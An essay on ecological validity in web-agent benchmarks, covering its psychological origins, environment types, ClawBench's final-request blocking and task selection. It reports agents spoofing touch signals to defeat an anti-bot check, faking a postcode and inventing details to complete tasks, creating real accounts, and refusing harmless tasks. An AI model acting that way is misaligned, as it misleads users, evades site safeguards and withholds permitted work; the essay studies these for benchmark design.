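# Ecological Validity in Agent Benchmarks: Live Websites and Fabricated Environments

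## What is ecological validity, and what are web agents tested on?

Ecological validity is the degree to which a test's setting, tasks and measured behaviour represent the real use that people draw conclusions about. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have disputed its meaning for decades, and developers of AI agents now use it too. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an autonomous or semi-autonomous system that uses a large language model to reason, plan and act. A web agent works through websites, reading pages, clicking and typing until it finishes the user's job or gives up.

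Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a method for judging the results. Each task has an instruction, a starting point and something to check the outcome against, often a reference answer (a stored answer or end state). A program, a person or a model judge (a language model that works from a record of the run) decides whether the agent completed the task. The success rate is the share of tasks judged complete.

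One task in WebVoyager, a widely used 2024 benchmark with 643 tasks on 15 public websites, is to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and has at least four stars. The agent starts on the recipe site Allrecipes. Software shows the model the page, the model replies with an action such as typing "zucchini lasagna" into the search box, and the software carries out the action in a browser and shows the model the result. After several rounds, the agent has opened a recipe, checked its stars and ingredients, and reported its title. A judge then checks the recipe against the conditions, and the task counts as a success if the recipe meets all of them. An agent that succeeds on 400 of the 643 tasks has a success rate of 62%.

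Many recipes could satisfy this task, so the judge checks the answer against a set of conditions. Other tasks have one right answer. For example, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of WebVoyager, added a task about the earnings-per-share target in a particular Adobe press release, for which the judge only has to compare figures.

Whether anyone may infer from the 62% how well the agent would serve a household that wants dinner is a question of ecological validity.

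### From cues to "real life"

Egon Brunswik, the psychologist who coined the term "ecological validity", used it in a much narrower sense, for a correlation coefficient. Someone guessing a stranger's age has to infer it from hair colour, skin, posture and clothes. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, use this example to separate three correlations in Brunswik's scheme. The correlation between a cue and the true age is the cue's ecological validity, the correlation between the cue and the guess is its utilization, and the correlation between the guess and the true age is the observer's achievement. Grey hair might have a fairly high ecological validity and clothing a low one, in which case a well-adjusted observer relies more on grey hair. In the passages from Brunswik that Wolf (2005) collected in *Brunswik’s original lens model*, low validity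 is the normal condition of an uncertain environment rather than a defect of an experiment, and an organism copes with it by combining cues.

Experiments could, however, misrepresent these correlations. Brunswik complained that in the rat studies of his day food was always behind the black door and never the white one, which gave door colour a validity of 1. Outside the laboratory, such correlations fall somewhere between the extremes. Brunswik's remedy was "representative design", in which experimenters sample situations from a defined population of situations, just as they sample people. His former student Kenneth Hammond writes in *Representative Design* (1998) that one may generalize only to the circumstances or objects one has sampled. Psychologists kept a double standard, recruiting hundreds of subjects to judge other people's traits but giving them only one person to judge. The same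 mistake is easy to make in agent testing. WebVoyager has 643 tasks, but they cover only 15 websites, so for a claim about websites in general the sample size is 15.

In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) called full representative design "a formidable task in practice" and expected hybrids of representative and conventional designs to become more common.

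The later sense, resemblance to real life, displaced his. Hammond could not say who had started it. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne and defends both uses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. By 1977 the newer meaning was common enough for the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner to summarise it as the view that a study is ecologically valid if it takes place in a naturalistic setting and involves everyday objects and activities. People often cite him for this view, but Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, rejected it as too simplistic. He argued that whether a study takes place in a natural setting or a laboratory does not by itself determine whether it is sound. For example, a laboratory is better than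 the home for studying how a small child behaves with its mother in a strange place, because the laboratory is unfamiliar to the child. He defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment, as the subjects experience it, has the properties the investigator supposes it to have.

For agents, this means that a live website is not automatically more ecologically valid than an invented one. A researcher who wants to know whether an agent will confirm a purchase without asking may do better with an invented shop, where a mistaken purchase spends no real money and the same checkout page can be shown a hundred times. This holds only if the agent takes the invented shop for a real one. Bronfenbrenner also required anyone who treats laboratory behaviour as representative of behaviour elsewhere to show an empirical relation between the two.

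The term "ecological validity" covers two things, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in a 2004 review of the long dispute over memory research, called representativeness and generalizability. *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*, an overview of tests for schizophrenia, makes a similar distinction. It treats the resemblance between a test's demands and those of daily life as a matter of judgement, whereas the field usually defines ecological validity by how well test performance predicts behaviour in the community. A copy of a web shop can look right to every visitor and still rank two agents in the wrong order, while a crude-looking test might rank them correctly. Inspection is therefore enough to judge resemblance, but checking the ranking requires a comparison of scores.

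### A term with too many uses

Ecological validity has so many meanings that some psychologists would drop the term. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, call the popular concept ill-formed and unspecific. Researchers rate experiments as natural or artificial, simple or complex, without saying by what measure. They were doing this as early as the 1890s, when Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural. Thorndike answered that Mills had not named one concrete thing that was unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues advise researchers to name the context they care about, such as attention while baking a cake or sitting in a waiting room, instead of referring to "real-world attention".

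Banaji (1989), however, warned that an "obsession with ecological validity of method" could compromise genuine accomplishments, and illustrated this with a mock history in which an "everyday chemistry movement" treated rising dough and curdling sauces as chemistry's proper subject.

Mark Schmuckler takes a milder view in *Ecological Validity*, an encyclopedia entry (Schmuckler, 2026). He notes that terms change and sees no great harm in departing from Brunswik's usage in itself. He objects to researchers using the phrase to tick a box for their own work or to attack other people's. In 2001 he had proposed judging a study separately on its setting, its stimuli and the responses it measures. In research on children's aggression, for example, the setting might be the school yard during free play, the stimuli the exchanges that lead up to a fight, and the response the actual blow.

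The division suits web agents well. The setting is the websites, the browser, the connection and any accounts the agent can use. The task material is the instruction and the content it concerns. The response is what the agent does and what the test records of it. A benchmark can be close to real use in some of these respects but not others. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, took its pages from real websites, but it has the agent predict the next action on a saved page, which isn't what users want from an agent.

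Holleman and colleagues' advice still applies inside each part, because a claim about "real use" has to specify whose use it means. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the lasagna task so that an agent fails if it finds its recipe on any site other than Allrecipes, partly because companies often restrict their agents to approved websites. That rule is more realistic for an office, but someone cooking at home would hardly care where the recipe came from.

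### Construct validity and reliability

Ecological validity is easy to confuse with construct validity, which concerns whether a benchmark measures what its makers claim it measures. WebVoyager contained a task to find the current world record for the men's 100 metres. People do look up such things, so the task may be realistic, but a model can often answer from memory, and its success then shows nothing about its ability to navigate the web. Conversely, a maze of nested menus may measure navigation well but resemble no website that people visit.

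Psychologists can make a measurement more reliable, meaning more consistent, by holding the surroundings constant and tightly controlling the task. But Gunther, Anaya and Perez Edgar (2022) caution that too much control produces tasks that translate poorly to life outside the laboratory. For example, a baby may attend differently to a picture of a toy on a screen than to the toy itself.

Agents add another source of variation, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Mohammadi and colleagues describe two measures of this. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds every time. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then pass@4 is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, while pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A frozen copy of a website removes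 the variation that comes from the site, but the agent's own variation remains in any environment.

### How agent researchers define the term

The most formal definition of ecological validity in agent research comes from *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for data analysis, not browsing. *AvalancheBench* defines a task as a tuple (Z, X, Q, A). Z is a hidden world, such as a fictional clothing brand with its products, customer types and a shipping delay. X is the data generated from that world, such as reviews and sales tables. Q is the set of questions, and A assigns each question its reference answer. The task is ecologically valid if Z, X and Q are representative of the real world.

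Experts in the field check the world against what real companies have, and the questions against what those companies ask. To test the generated text and documents, an expert sees one generated and one human-made example in random order and says which is synthetic. The makers keep revising the generator until the experts' guesses are close to chance. They do not ask experts to validate the statistical distributions inside the world, because a good system should solve the task whatever the distribution.

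Brunswik would have objected, because he wanted at least the range of each variable, and preferably its distribution, to match a defined set of conditions. The makers' reason is fair if the aim is to find out whether a system can solve a problem at all. It is weaker if the aim is to measure a success rate, which is an average and changes with the mix of easy and hard cases. The definition also leaves out the response, so a task could satisfy it even if the agent had to write the kind of report no manager would request.

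For Akkil and colleagues, ecological validity depends on whether the assigned task "truly reflects how agents are used in the wild". This is closer to how people ordinarily speak, and it means that judging a benchmark's validity requires evidence about what users do with agents.

### What agents meet in a test

Benchmark makers supply the websites in several ways. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reviews many of these methods and introduces a new benchmark. The task counts below for Mind2Web, WebArena and WebForge come from that paper.

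| Environment | What responds to the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Live site | A public website outside the makers' control | WebVoyager: 15 sites, among them Amazon and Google Flights |
| Recording | Stored pages, traffic or tool responses from a real service | Mind2Web: 2,350 tasks on saved pages from 137 websites |
| Self-hosted real software | Working web applications on the makers' own servers | WebArena: four applications, 812 tasks |
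| Replica | A controlled copy of a named website | A look-alike of Booking.com with the same calendar and invented hotels |
| Generated website | A site invented for the test, usually by a language model | WebForge: 934 tasks on machine-written sites |
| Mocked tool | A program that returns prepared responses | A search tool that returns a synthetic URL (a made-up web address) and supplies the text when the agent opens it |

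Mocked tools are common where an agent could do damage. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that developers may test a simple agent that cannot edit anything directly in its working environment, but will probably test one that changes many connected systems in a sandbox or against a mocked interface.

The live site is the only entry in the table whose state the benchmark's makers don't control. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. When the agent takes an action a in state s, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′. The agent sees only an observation, such as the page on its screen, and never the state itself, which includes stock levels and other customers' bookings. Makers who run their own site choose the starting state and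 the software behind P, so they can reset everything and run the test again. On a live site they know neither, and both may change between runs.

### The trade-off

Nearly all researchers in the field describe the choice between realistic and controlled environments in similar terms. Mohammadi and colleagues write that realistic environments cost more and can be less secure, while controlled ones are simpler but usually less representative of final performance. Li and colleagues give two more reasons for simulation: it protects privacy, and real situations do not repeat. Akkil and colleagues say that sandboxes allow repeatable testing but lack the full complexity of real web interfaces, so they use live tasks and accept the work of maintaining them.

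Yuan and colleagues add scalability to realism and reproducibility, and call the three a "benchmark trilemma". They argue that live benchmarks are realistic, but content drift (a change in what a page returns while its address still works) gradually spoils the tasks. Controlled environments such as WebArena are reproducible but too clean, with no pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. Both are hard to scale because people must write and maintain the tasks by hand.

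This is looser than a true trilemma, in which a benchmark could have any two of the three by giving up the last. Yuan and colleagues describe live and controlled benchmarks as each having only one of the three, and both require laborious curation. They think the conflict can be avoided and present WebForge as the solution. In WebForge, AI agents build the websites and then add the missing pop-ups and delays.

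The case for WebForge is good on reproducibility and scale but thinner on realism. Pop-ups and delays add realism to the setting, but the tasks are sampled from what language models propose rather than what users have requested. Every task passed a solvability check, and the difficulty levels work as intended (Gemini-3-Pro fell from 86.4% on the easiest to 58.0% on the hardest), but a site could pass both tests and be nothing like the web. This gap extends beyond WebForge. Li and colleagues found that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, while ways to measure its fidelity remain under-researched.

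## What do live websites demand that copies leave out?

The best argument for testing agents on live sites is that people who copy a website can include only the obstacles they know about. A real shop's pages run code from its advertisers, payment company and security supplier, none of whom wrote it with a benchmark in mind. If some of that code stops agents, a live test will reveal it even if nobody predicted it. Live testing also makes it easier to cover many sites, because copying 144 websites would take a team a long time, while sending an agent to 144 addresses takes little work.

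How much weight the argument carries depends on what the copies are actually missing.

### What real pages contain

An agent may work from screenshots, the page's code, or both. The browser stores the code as a tree of nested elements called the document object model, or DOM. The browser uses the DOM to build an accessibility tree, which gives screen readers the name and function of each button and field. The web.dev developer guide *Build agent-friendly websites* describes the accessibility tree as a map of the page without its visual styling, and warns that relying on a single kind of input leaves gaps in an agent's understanding.

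The table lists ten features of production websites that copies often lack. Examples that name a site come from the agent runs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues recorded on live websites for *ClawBench* (2026).

| Feature | What it is | How it can trip up an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded frame | A page inside the page, often an advert or a card-payment form from another company | Scripts on the outer page cannot read a frame from another company's address |
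| Shadow DOM | A sealed-off part of the page's code that holds one component | Ordinary scripts cannot find the buttons inside |
| Canvas | A rectangle on which the site's code paints a picture | The page's code has no text or buttons there to read |
| Date picker | A calendar or a set of boxes for choosing a date | On the insurance site Insurify, filling the month box directly had no effect, and the agent had to type the date |
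| Pop-up | A window that opens over the page, such as a newsletter offer | It covers the button the agent needs |
| Consent banner | A request to accept cookies | On the scheduling site Doodle, an agent had to deal with the banner before starting on a poll |
| Login flow | Registration, passwords and emailed codes | On Instacart, an agent entered its email address and never reached the checkout |
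| Validation rule | A check that refuses incomplete or badly formed entries | DoorDash required three sauces with a box of chicken nuggets |
| Regional variant | Content or rules that depend on the visitor's location | Insurify, a US service, refused the user's Toronto postcode |
| Anti-bot defence | Software that tries to detect and stop automated visitors | Zillow asked the agent to press and hold a button to prove it was human, then denied it access |

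According to the software vendor Webfuse, developers commonly use shadow DOM for date pickers, form controls and product configurators, so an agent that works through ordinary scripts can miss the part of the page it needs.

Awkward interface components no longer stop the best agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which draw much of their interface on a canvas. The agents worked only through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, and models lost points mostly by misreading the screen. Office for the web is a live service, but the testers supplied the files in a OneDrive folder, and no task resembled a checkout or a job application.

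Makers of copies can also include clutter. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) describes a clone of the homepage of the *Tiroler Tageszeitung*, an Austrian newspaper, with banner adverts, adverts styled as articles, interactive adverts and the original's complicated DOM. Careless code is just as easy to reproduce. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) reports a test in which two buttons had misleading hidden labels of the kind that screen readers announce. When asked to save a document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs. The test did not need a live site, but it did need someone who knew what to look for. Zecchini works for Merj, a consultancy with an interest in such problems, and cautions that the findings apply only to the model versions tested.

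Anything that depends on a company's own servers is harder to imitate. A copy can display a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, but its makers don't know the security vendor's private rules for deciding who has to solve one. Fraud checks on new accounts are hard to copy for the same reason. Live testing has its clearest advantage with these server-dependent features, although they also cause it the most trouble.

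### What ClawBench found

ClawBench gives agents 153 tasks on 144 live websites, such as ordering groceries, booking a dog walker or applying for a job. Earlier live benchmarks mostly asked agents to look things up, but every ClawBench task is meant to end in a submission. In the newest results for these tasks, on NAIL Group's *ClawBench* project page, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 61.4%. The page still lists the top score as 33.3%, the best result in the original paper, which was first released in April 2026.

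| Model | Success rate in the paper (OpenClaw) | Newer success rate (Hermes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | – | 24.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | – |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | – |

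OpenClaw and Hermes are harnesses, the software that connects a model to the browser. With Hermes, Sonnet 4.6 gained more than 23 percentage points and GPT-5.4 nearly quadrupled its score. Changes in the websites between the runs may explain some of this. Even so, the paper's results understated what was possible. In the paper, 85 tasks were solved by at least one of the eight models and 68 by none. Opus 4.6 later passed 94, so it must have completed at least nine of those 68.

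NAIL Group, which built the benchmark, has since added a second task set, V2. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, a leaderboard page for the benchmark, lists 130 V2 tasks on 63 platforms, scored in two stages. A program first checks whether the agent triggered the right final request, and then a model judge checks whether the contents match the instruction, so an agent that sends dinner to the wrong address fails. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the right request in 54.6% of V2 tasks. Its success rate was 44.6% when the judge resolved ambiguous cases in its favor and 24.6% when the judge did not. For GPT-5.5, the two success rates were 35.4% and 18.5%. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the office results suggest that their successors operate a browser much better.

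Zhang and colleagues gathered the original tasks by asking participants to list websites they used regularly and propose realistic errands that involved submitting information. Annotators turned each proposal into an instruction with a starting address, any files the agent would need, and a description of the expected end state. They removed duplicates and unsuitable tasks, and a person then carried out every remaining task in the same browser set-up the agents would use. The median run took under four and a half minutes for humans and almost ten for Sonnet 4.6.

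Each agent starts with a clean browser, with no cookies or history. It acts for an invented Toronto resident called Alex Green, who has an address, a résumé and a new email account, and it has 30 minutes to finish. The benchmark keeps five records of the run:

- a video of the session
- a screenshot for each action
- the network traffic
- the agent's messages, including its reasoning
- every click, keystroke and scroll in the browser

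These records let other researchers examine a failure after the website has changed, though they cannot repeat the run under the same conditions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agents for the paper's results by comparing each run with the human one. Zhang and colleagues checked its verdicts against a human reviewer's. The two agreed on 93% of tasks when Sonnet 4.6 was the agent and 85% when GPT-5.4 was. The 85% overstates the judge's reliability, because a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the reviewer 92% of the time. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's runs and the reviewer passed 13, but they disagreed on 23 tasks, so they had no pass in common. GPT-5.4's total of 6.5% is roughly right because the two counts are close, but it's unclear which tasks the model completed.

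### Why agents failed

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs closely and labelled the causes, sometimes more than one per run. The most common cause was anti-bot defences (eight runs), followed by stopping before the final submission (seven) and getting stuck at login or registration (five). The agent also picked the wrong product in four runs, fell into runaway loops in three, and invented details, such as a phone number, in two.

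Failed runs often involved more actions than successful ones. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 browser calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded, and one failed attempt on Airbnb reached 1,204 recorded actions. Agents spent much of the extra effort repeating things that had not worked. On Zillow, GLM-5 held down the "Press & Hold" button for three seconds without success, correctly identified this as bot protection, tried sending the page fake touch and mouse signals, and eventually switched to another rental site. On Doodle, Gemini 3 Flash spent 125 of its 163 turns repeating a malformed command.

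The agents' typing and mouse use differed from people's in ways the anti-bot software could detect. Agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 to 270 for people using the same browser. The agents also produced no mouse movement between clicks.

Six of the eight models often failed at the last confirmation step, where the agent had the form open but never pressed the button. GPT-5.4, by contrast, ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and its median run made four browser calls and sent no network requests. It therefore never opened a page in at least half of its runs, so a website can't have been the obstacle in those runs. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds.

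Zhang and colleagues contrast models' scores on ClawBench with the much higher scores reported on controlled benchmarks such as WebArena. But the benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their websites, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the gap comes from the environment.

### Stopping the final request

An agent that succeeds at these errands would order real food and apply for real jobs. ClawBench prevents this by blocking a single message, the HTTP request with which the browser asks the site's server to commit the transaction. It works as follows:

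1. A person performs the task in the benchmark's browser and identifies the request that would commit it.
2. The annotator writes a rule that describes the request's address, its method (usually POST, which sends data to a server) and the fields it must contain. The dataset page of NAIL Group's *ClawBench* gives an example for TaskRabbit, where people hire help with odd jobs. It matches any POST to TaskRabbit's US or Canadian address for creating a job or confirming a booking.
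3. While the agent works, a monitoring program connected to the browser compares outgoing requests with the rule. It lets searches, page loads, logins and other traffic through.
4. When a request matches, the program saves its contents and discards the request, so the site never receives it. It then shuts down the agent.
5. The judge decides from the saved contents and the rest of the record whether the agent did what the user asked.

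The agent uses the real site up to the last click. In the human runs, the program intercepted every annotated final request that the person reached and never blocked ordinary navigation.

Purchases are handled differently. On its project page, NAIL Group walks through an order for pad thai on Uber Eats and describes the program intercepting it. But the rule for that task contains a placeholder that can't match any request. Elsewhere on the page, NAIL Group explains that tasks requiring payment use such placeholders because the agent has no valid card. These tasks therefore rely on the fake card to prevent the purchase. That should be enough wherever payment comes first, but a shop that lets customers pay on collection might well accept the order.

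Only some of the scores are based on a blocked request. The program blocked a final request in 111 of the paper's 1,224 agent runs, but the judge passed 215. So at least 104 passes, nearly half, depend on the judge's assessment that the agent had gone as far as it could.

The blocking can also end a run early. In the paper's main example of an agent that fails to commit, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in its basket at the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, went to the checkout, and was halfway through typing the street address when the recording stopped, less than three minutes into the run. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow through, but they also mention that the shop's software had automatically sent a draft of the order, with the address still blank, and that this draft triggered the rule. Since a match shuts down the agent, the benchmark seems to have interrupted an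 agent that was still working. It is unclear how many of the other near misses ended this way.

### What safety rules out

The method is safe only if one identifiable request separates preparation from commitment. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out a good deal of ordinary life:

- payments and subscriptions with no safe point at which to stop them
- sites that insist on a code sent to a phone, or on government identification
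- changes to account settings that the program could not contain
- chains of irreversible steps, such as cancelling one booking in order to make another

The stated exclusions include paid subscriptions without qualification, although the published tasks include an annual gym-app membership. NAIL Group's placeholder rules presumably explain the discrepancy.

These exclusions make the setting less realistic because they often remove the tasks in which a mistake would harm the user most. Banking, for example, routinely requires phone codes. Because the run stops at the final request, the agent also never has to deal with the site's response, such as a declined card, an item that sold out during checkout, or a confirmation page with the wrong date. Someone who delegates a purchase needs an agent that notices these problems. ClawBench cannot test for this, but a controlled shop can, because its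 makers can let the order go through.

An agent can also complete the final step without producing a useful result. Qwen 3.5 passed the Insurify task by replacing Alex Green's Toronto postcode with one from New York. It obtained car-insurance quotes, as instructed, but for a city where the user does not live.

### Effects on other people

The program blocks one kind of request per task, so everything else the agent sends reaches real companies. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 of these requests, all of types that can change data on a server. About 57% went to advertising and tracking services. They inspected by hand the 464 requests whose wording suggested a commitment, such as "submit" or "payment", and found only draft checkouts, price previews and payment forms loading. This suggests that no purchases went through, though a search for such words could miss a message to a stranger.

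One of the benchmark's own runs may have sent such a message. An agent that was supposed to submit a rental application on Zillow instead ended up with a contact message on viewit.ca, another rental site. The task's blocking rule covered only Zillow's address, so it could not have stopped a message on viewit.ca. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether a landlord received it. In the Insurify run, according to the published account, the agent submitted its request for quotes and then reached the results page, which is odd if the program had blocked the request. If the request got through, Insurify received a made-up driver's details.

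Agents also leave accounts behind. Qwen 3.5 registered a real Doodle account under the invented identity before the program stopped its poll.

The load on servers is small at this scale. Sonnet 4.6's median run generated 710 requests, slightly fewer than a person's 777, and the paper's agent runs come to eight or nine visits per website. A company that used the same tasks to train agents could send millions. Even modest traffic can mislead a site's owner. Zecchini points out that an agent that retries a form eleven times can look like one unusually persistent customer. Enough such visits would distort the experiments companies run on their own pages.

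None of these companies agreed to take part. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to respect websites' policies, keep traffic low and avoid extending the benchmark to tasks that create real obligations. They also say the benchmark is not meant for bypassing access controls, anti-bot systems or terms of service. But their scoring rules conflict with this guidance, as the treatment of CAPTCHAs shows.

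### Does a blocked agent count as a failed agent?

An agent that meets a CAPTCHA in ClawBench must try to solve it, and fails the task if it cannot. NAIL Group defends this rule on the grounds that the benchmark is about production websites as they are, and that frontier models have solved some of these CAPTCHAs. The rule is fair from the user's point of view, because someone who asked for groceries is left without them whether the agent misread the page or Instacart blocked it.

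De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Get In, Decide, Prove* that a failure on a live site "mixes what the agent could not do with what the site did not allow". They tested the sites instead of the agents, comparing merchants while keeping the visitor's task and method fixed. Of 555 merchant websites, 105 had a home page that neither a simple program nor an automated browser could read when each identified itself. The share was 8% among sports and venue sites, 29% among retailers and 43% among the 35 travel sites. A benchmark with many travel tasks would therefore make any openly automated agent look worse, regardless of its ability.

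An agent can also fail on a site that doesn't block it, because the site leaves out information the agent needs. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe a resort whose page gave a nightly rate, including a mandatory charge, but did not mention tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was affordable. In their assessment of 330 online shops, the full price was clear at only 18. An agent that declines to book without knowing the full price has arguably done its job, but a benchmark that requires a booking would count this as a failure.

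The comparison of merchants is limited because its automated visitors announced themselves and never tried to get past a barrier, whereas many commercial agents work inside the customer's own browser and look like the customer. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues report results for that kind of access separately and warn that findings for one kind of visitor do not carry over to another. The law on such access is unsettled. In August 2026, a US federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself.

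This also weakens the claim that users' agents meet the same barriers. ClawBench's agents use a new browser with no cookies or customer history, which a site may well treat as more suspicious than a regular shopper's browser. The claim holds for services that run a fresh browser for every task, but someone would have to test it for an assistant that works in the user's own browser. The sites also don't account for all the failures. Sonnet 4.6 did far better in Hermes than in OpenClaw, so the software around the model probably caused much of its trouble in the paper, either by handling pages badly or by being easier to detect.

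Benchmark makers would do better to report blocked runs as a separate outcome, along with the kind of browser used and whether it identified itself as automated. Readers could then count these runs as failures when checking whether a service works today, or exclude them when comparing models. ClawBench already passes an agent that has completed every step before the site requires a phone number. Treating agents that stop at a CAPTCHA the same way would remove the incentive to bypass it, but it would also mean passing agents that hadn't completed the user's task.

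## Do live-web tasks match what people want done?

A task can be unrealistic even if the website is real. For example, a benchmark can have an agent search Amazon for something no shopper would ask for. Fabricated environments can also include realistic tasks, since an invented help desk can be given a complaint that a real customer wrote.

### WebVoyager's tasks

WebVoyager is the best-known benchmark that uses live websites but has doubtful tasks. Some were rewritten from Mind2Web, and others were generated by a language model. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) objected in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the tasks were too simple, lacked variety and covered only 15 websites. They tested this with a deliberately crude agent that wrote a Google query, opened a search result and looked for the answer there, without doing anything else on the site. It solved 51% of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

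Online-Mind2Web, the replacement from Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, whose tasks came from crowdworkers, and rewrote another 24. They took 34 from a later adaptation of Mind2Web and wrote the remaining 75 themselves, for high-traffic sites. They found that 47% of the Mind2Web tasks they sampled were invalid or had outdated solutions, so they removed ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and tasks on sites with strong bot protection. The search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample from the new benchmark.

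Full-scale agents did worse on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. The developers of Browser Use and of OpenAI's Operator had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, when people judged the runs, Operator scored highest of six agents at 61%, and Browser Use scored 30%. Some of the drop comes from the judging, because WebVoyager's model judge often passed runs that had failed.

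The search test shows that WebVoyager is a poor measure of navigation. It is weaker evidence about whether people want such tasks done, since someone who needs a fact is served equally well if the agent finds it through Google. The search agent succeeded on almost half of Online-Mind2Web's easy tasks, about the same rate as on WebVoyager, even though three quarters of Online-Mind2Web's tasks originally came from crowdworkers. People evidently also propose tasks that can be done through search, so the gap between the two benchmarks is at least partly due to difficulty.

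Xue and colleagues also told the full-scale agents not to use Google. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the official leaderboard, still requires each run to start at the named website, because agents that pick their own sites may face easier or harder versions of the task. A home user would seldom care which site the agent used, as with the lasagna recipe that had to come from Allrecipes.

The best agents now complete nearly all of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web. In the human-judged ranking on Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, Hark's Handoff leads with 97.67% (293 tasks), and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 has 97.3%, one task fewer. Careerflow, which supplies the human judges, also mentions that the makers of a third agent, Blink, report a perfect score, but Blink does not appear in the ranking. Yutori's *What's New* (2026) describes the benchmark as effectively saturated.

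How much such a score means to a user depends on the tasks. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard page, gives three examples:

- open the page on Discogs, a music database, with an overview of how to submit releases
- open the reviews of a recipe with beef sirloin
- find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month

All three end with the right page on the screen. A job seeker would probably also want help with the applications, which is the kind of task ClawBench includes.

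### Why live benchmarks favour lookups

A lookup task changes nothing on the website, so researchers can repeat it without ordering goods or writing to strangers. It is also easy to score if the reference answer never changes.

These conveniences determine which tasks are kept. *AssistantBench* (2024) asked people for time-consuming web tasks that they had recently had to do. It also asked experts for the professional websites they used, but dropped those that required a login. Xue and colleagues point out that AssistantBench is also limited to questions whose answers stay the same over time. *BrowserArena* (2025) notes that WebVoyager likewise omits sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA.

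Benchmark makers who want agents to change something on a website often use replicas instead of live sites. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) takes its 38 information tasks from a live-web benchmark and runs all 36 of its action tasks on replicas. It discarded a further 12 live tasks because the site blocked automated access or did not load.

The selection excludes much of what an assistant might do. Email, banking, calendars and most workplace systems require logins. The answer to a question about tonight's cheapest flight changes over time, and a request to change a delivery address produces a result rather than an answer. Requests that depend on taste, such as finding a pleasant hotel, have many acceptable results, and comparing them with a stored answer would mark most of them wrong.

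The same preference for convenience affects agent testing as a whole. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involve management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. They conclude that benchmark makers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and results are easy to verify.

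Their figures also allow a comparison between live and controlled benchmarks. In samples of 300 tasks each, WebVoyager covered 30% of the work domains and 34% of the skills in their scheme, while the self-hosted WebArena covered 39% and 44%. This is a crude measure of breadth, since one matching task may be enough to count a domain as covered, but it doesn't suggest that using live websites brought in a wider range of work.

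Tests on live services can include tasks that make changes. In the office test by Artificial Analysis, agents edited the testers' own files, so nobody else was affected, and a program checked the saved results item by item. But errands that involve a shop or a landlord could affect other people.

The office tasks may also be unrealistic in another way, because someone who wants a spreadsheet corrected has little reason to insist that the agent use a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, at a half to a third of the cost, when Artificial Analysis gave them code tools instead.

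### Where the tasks come from

Researchers who want authentic tasks have to find out what people need, and every method has its own bias. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) observes that experts who design tasks can easily control the difficulty and requirements but may leave out some conditions of real delegation. Tasks converted from real requests preserve the actual objects of the work, but their coverage depends on the source and the filtering.

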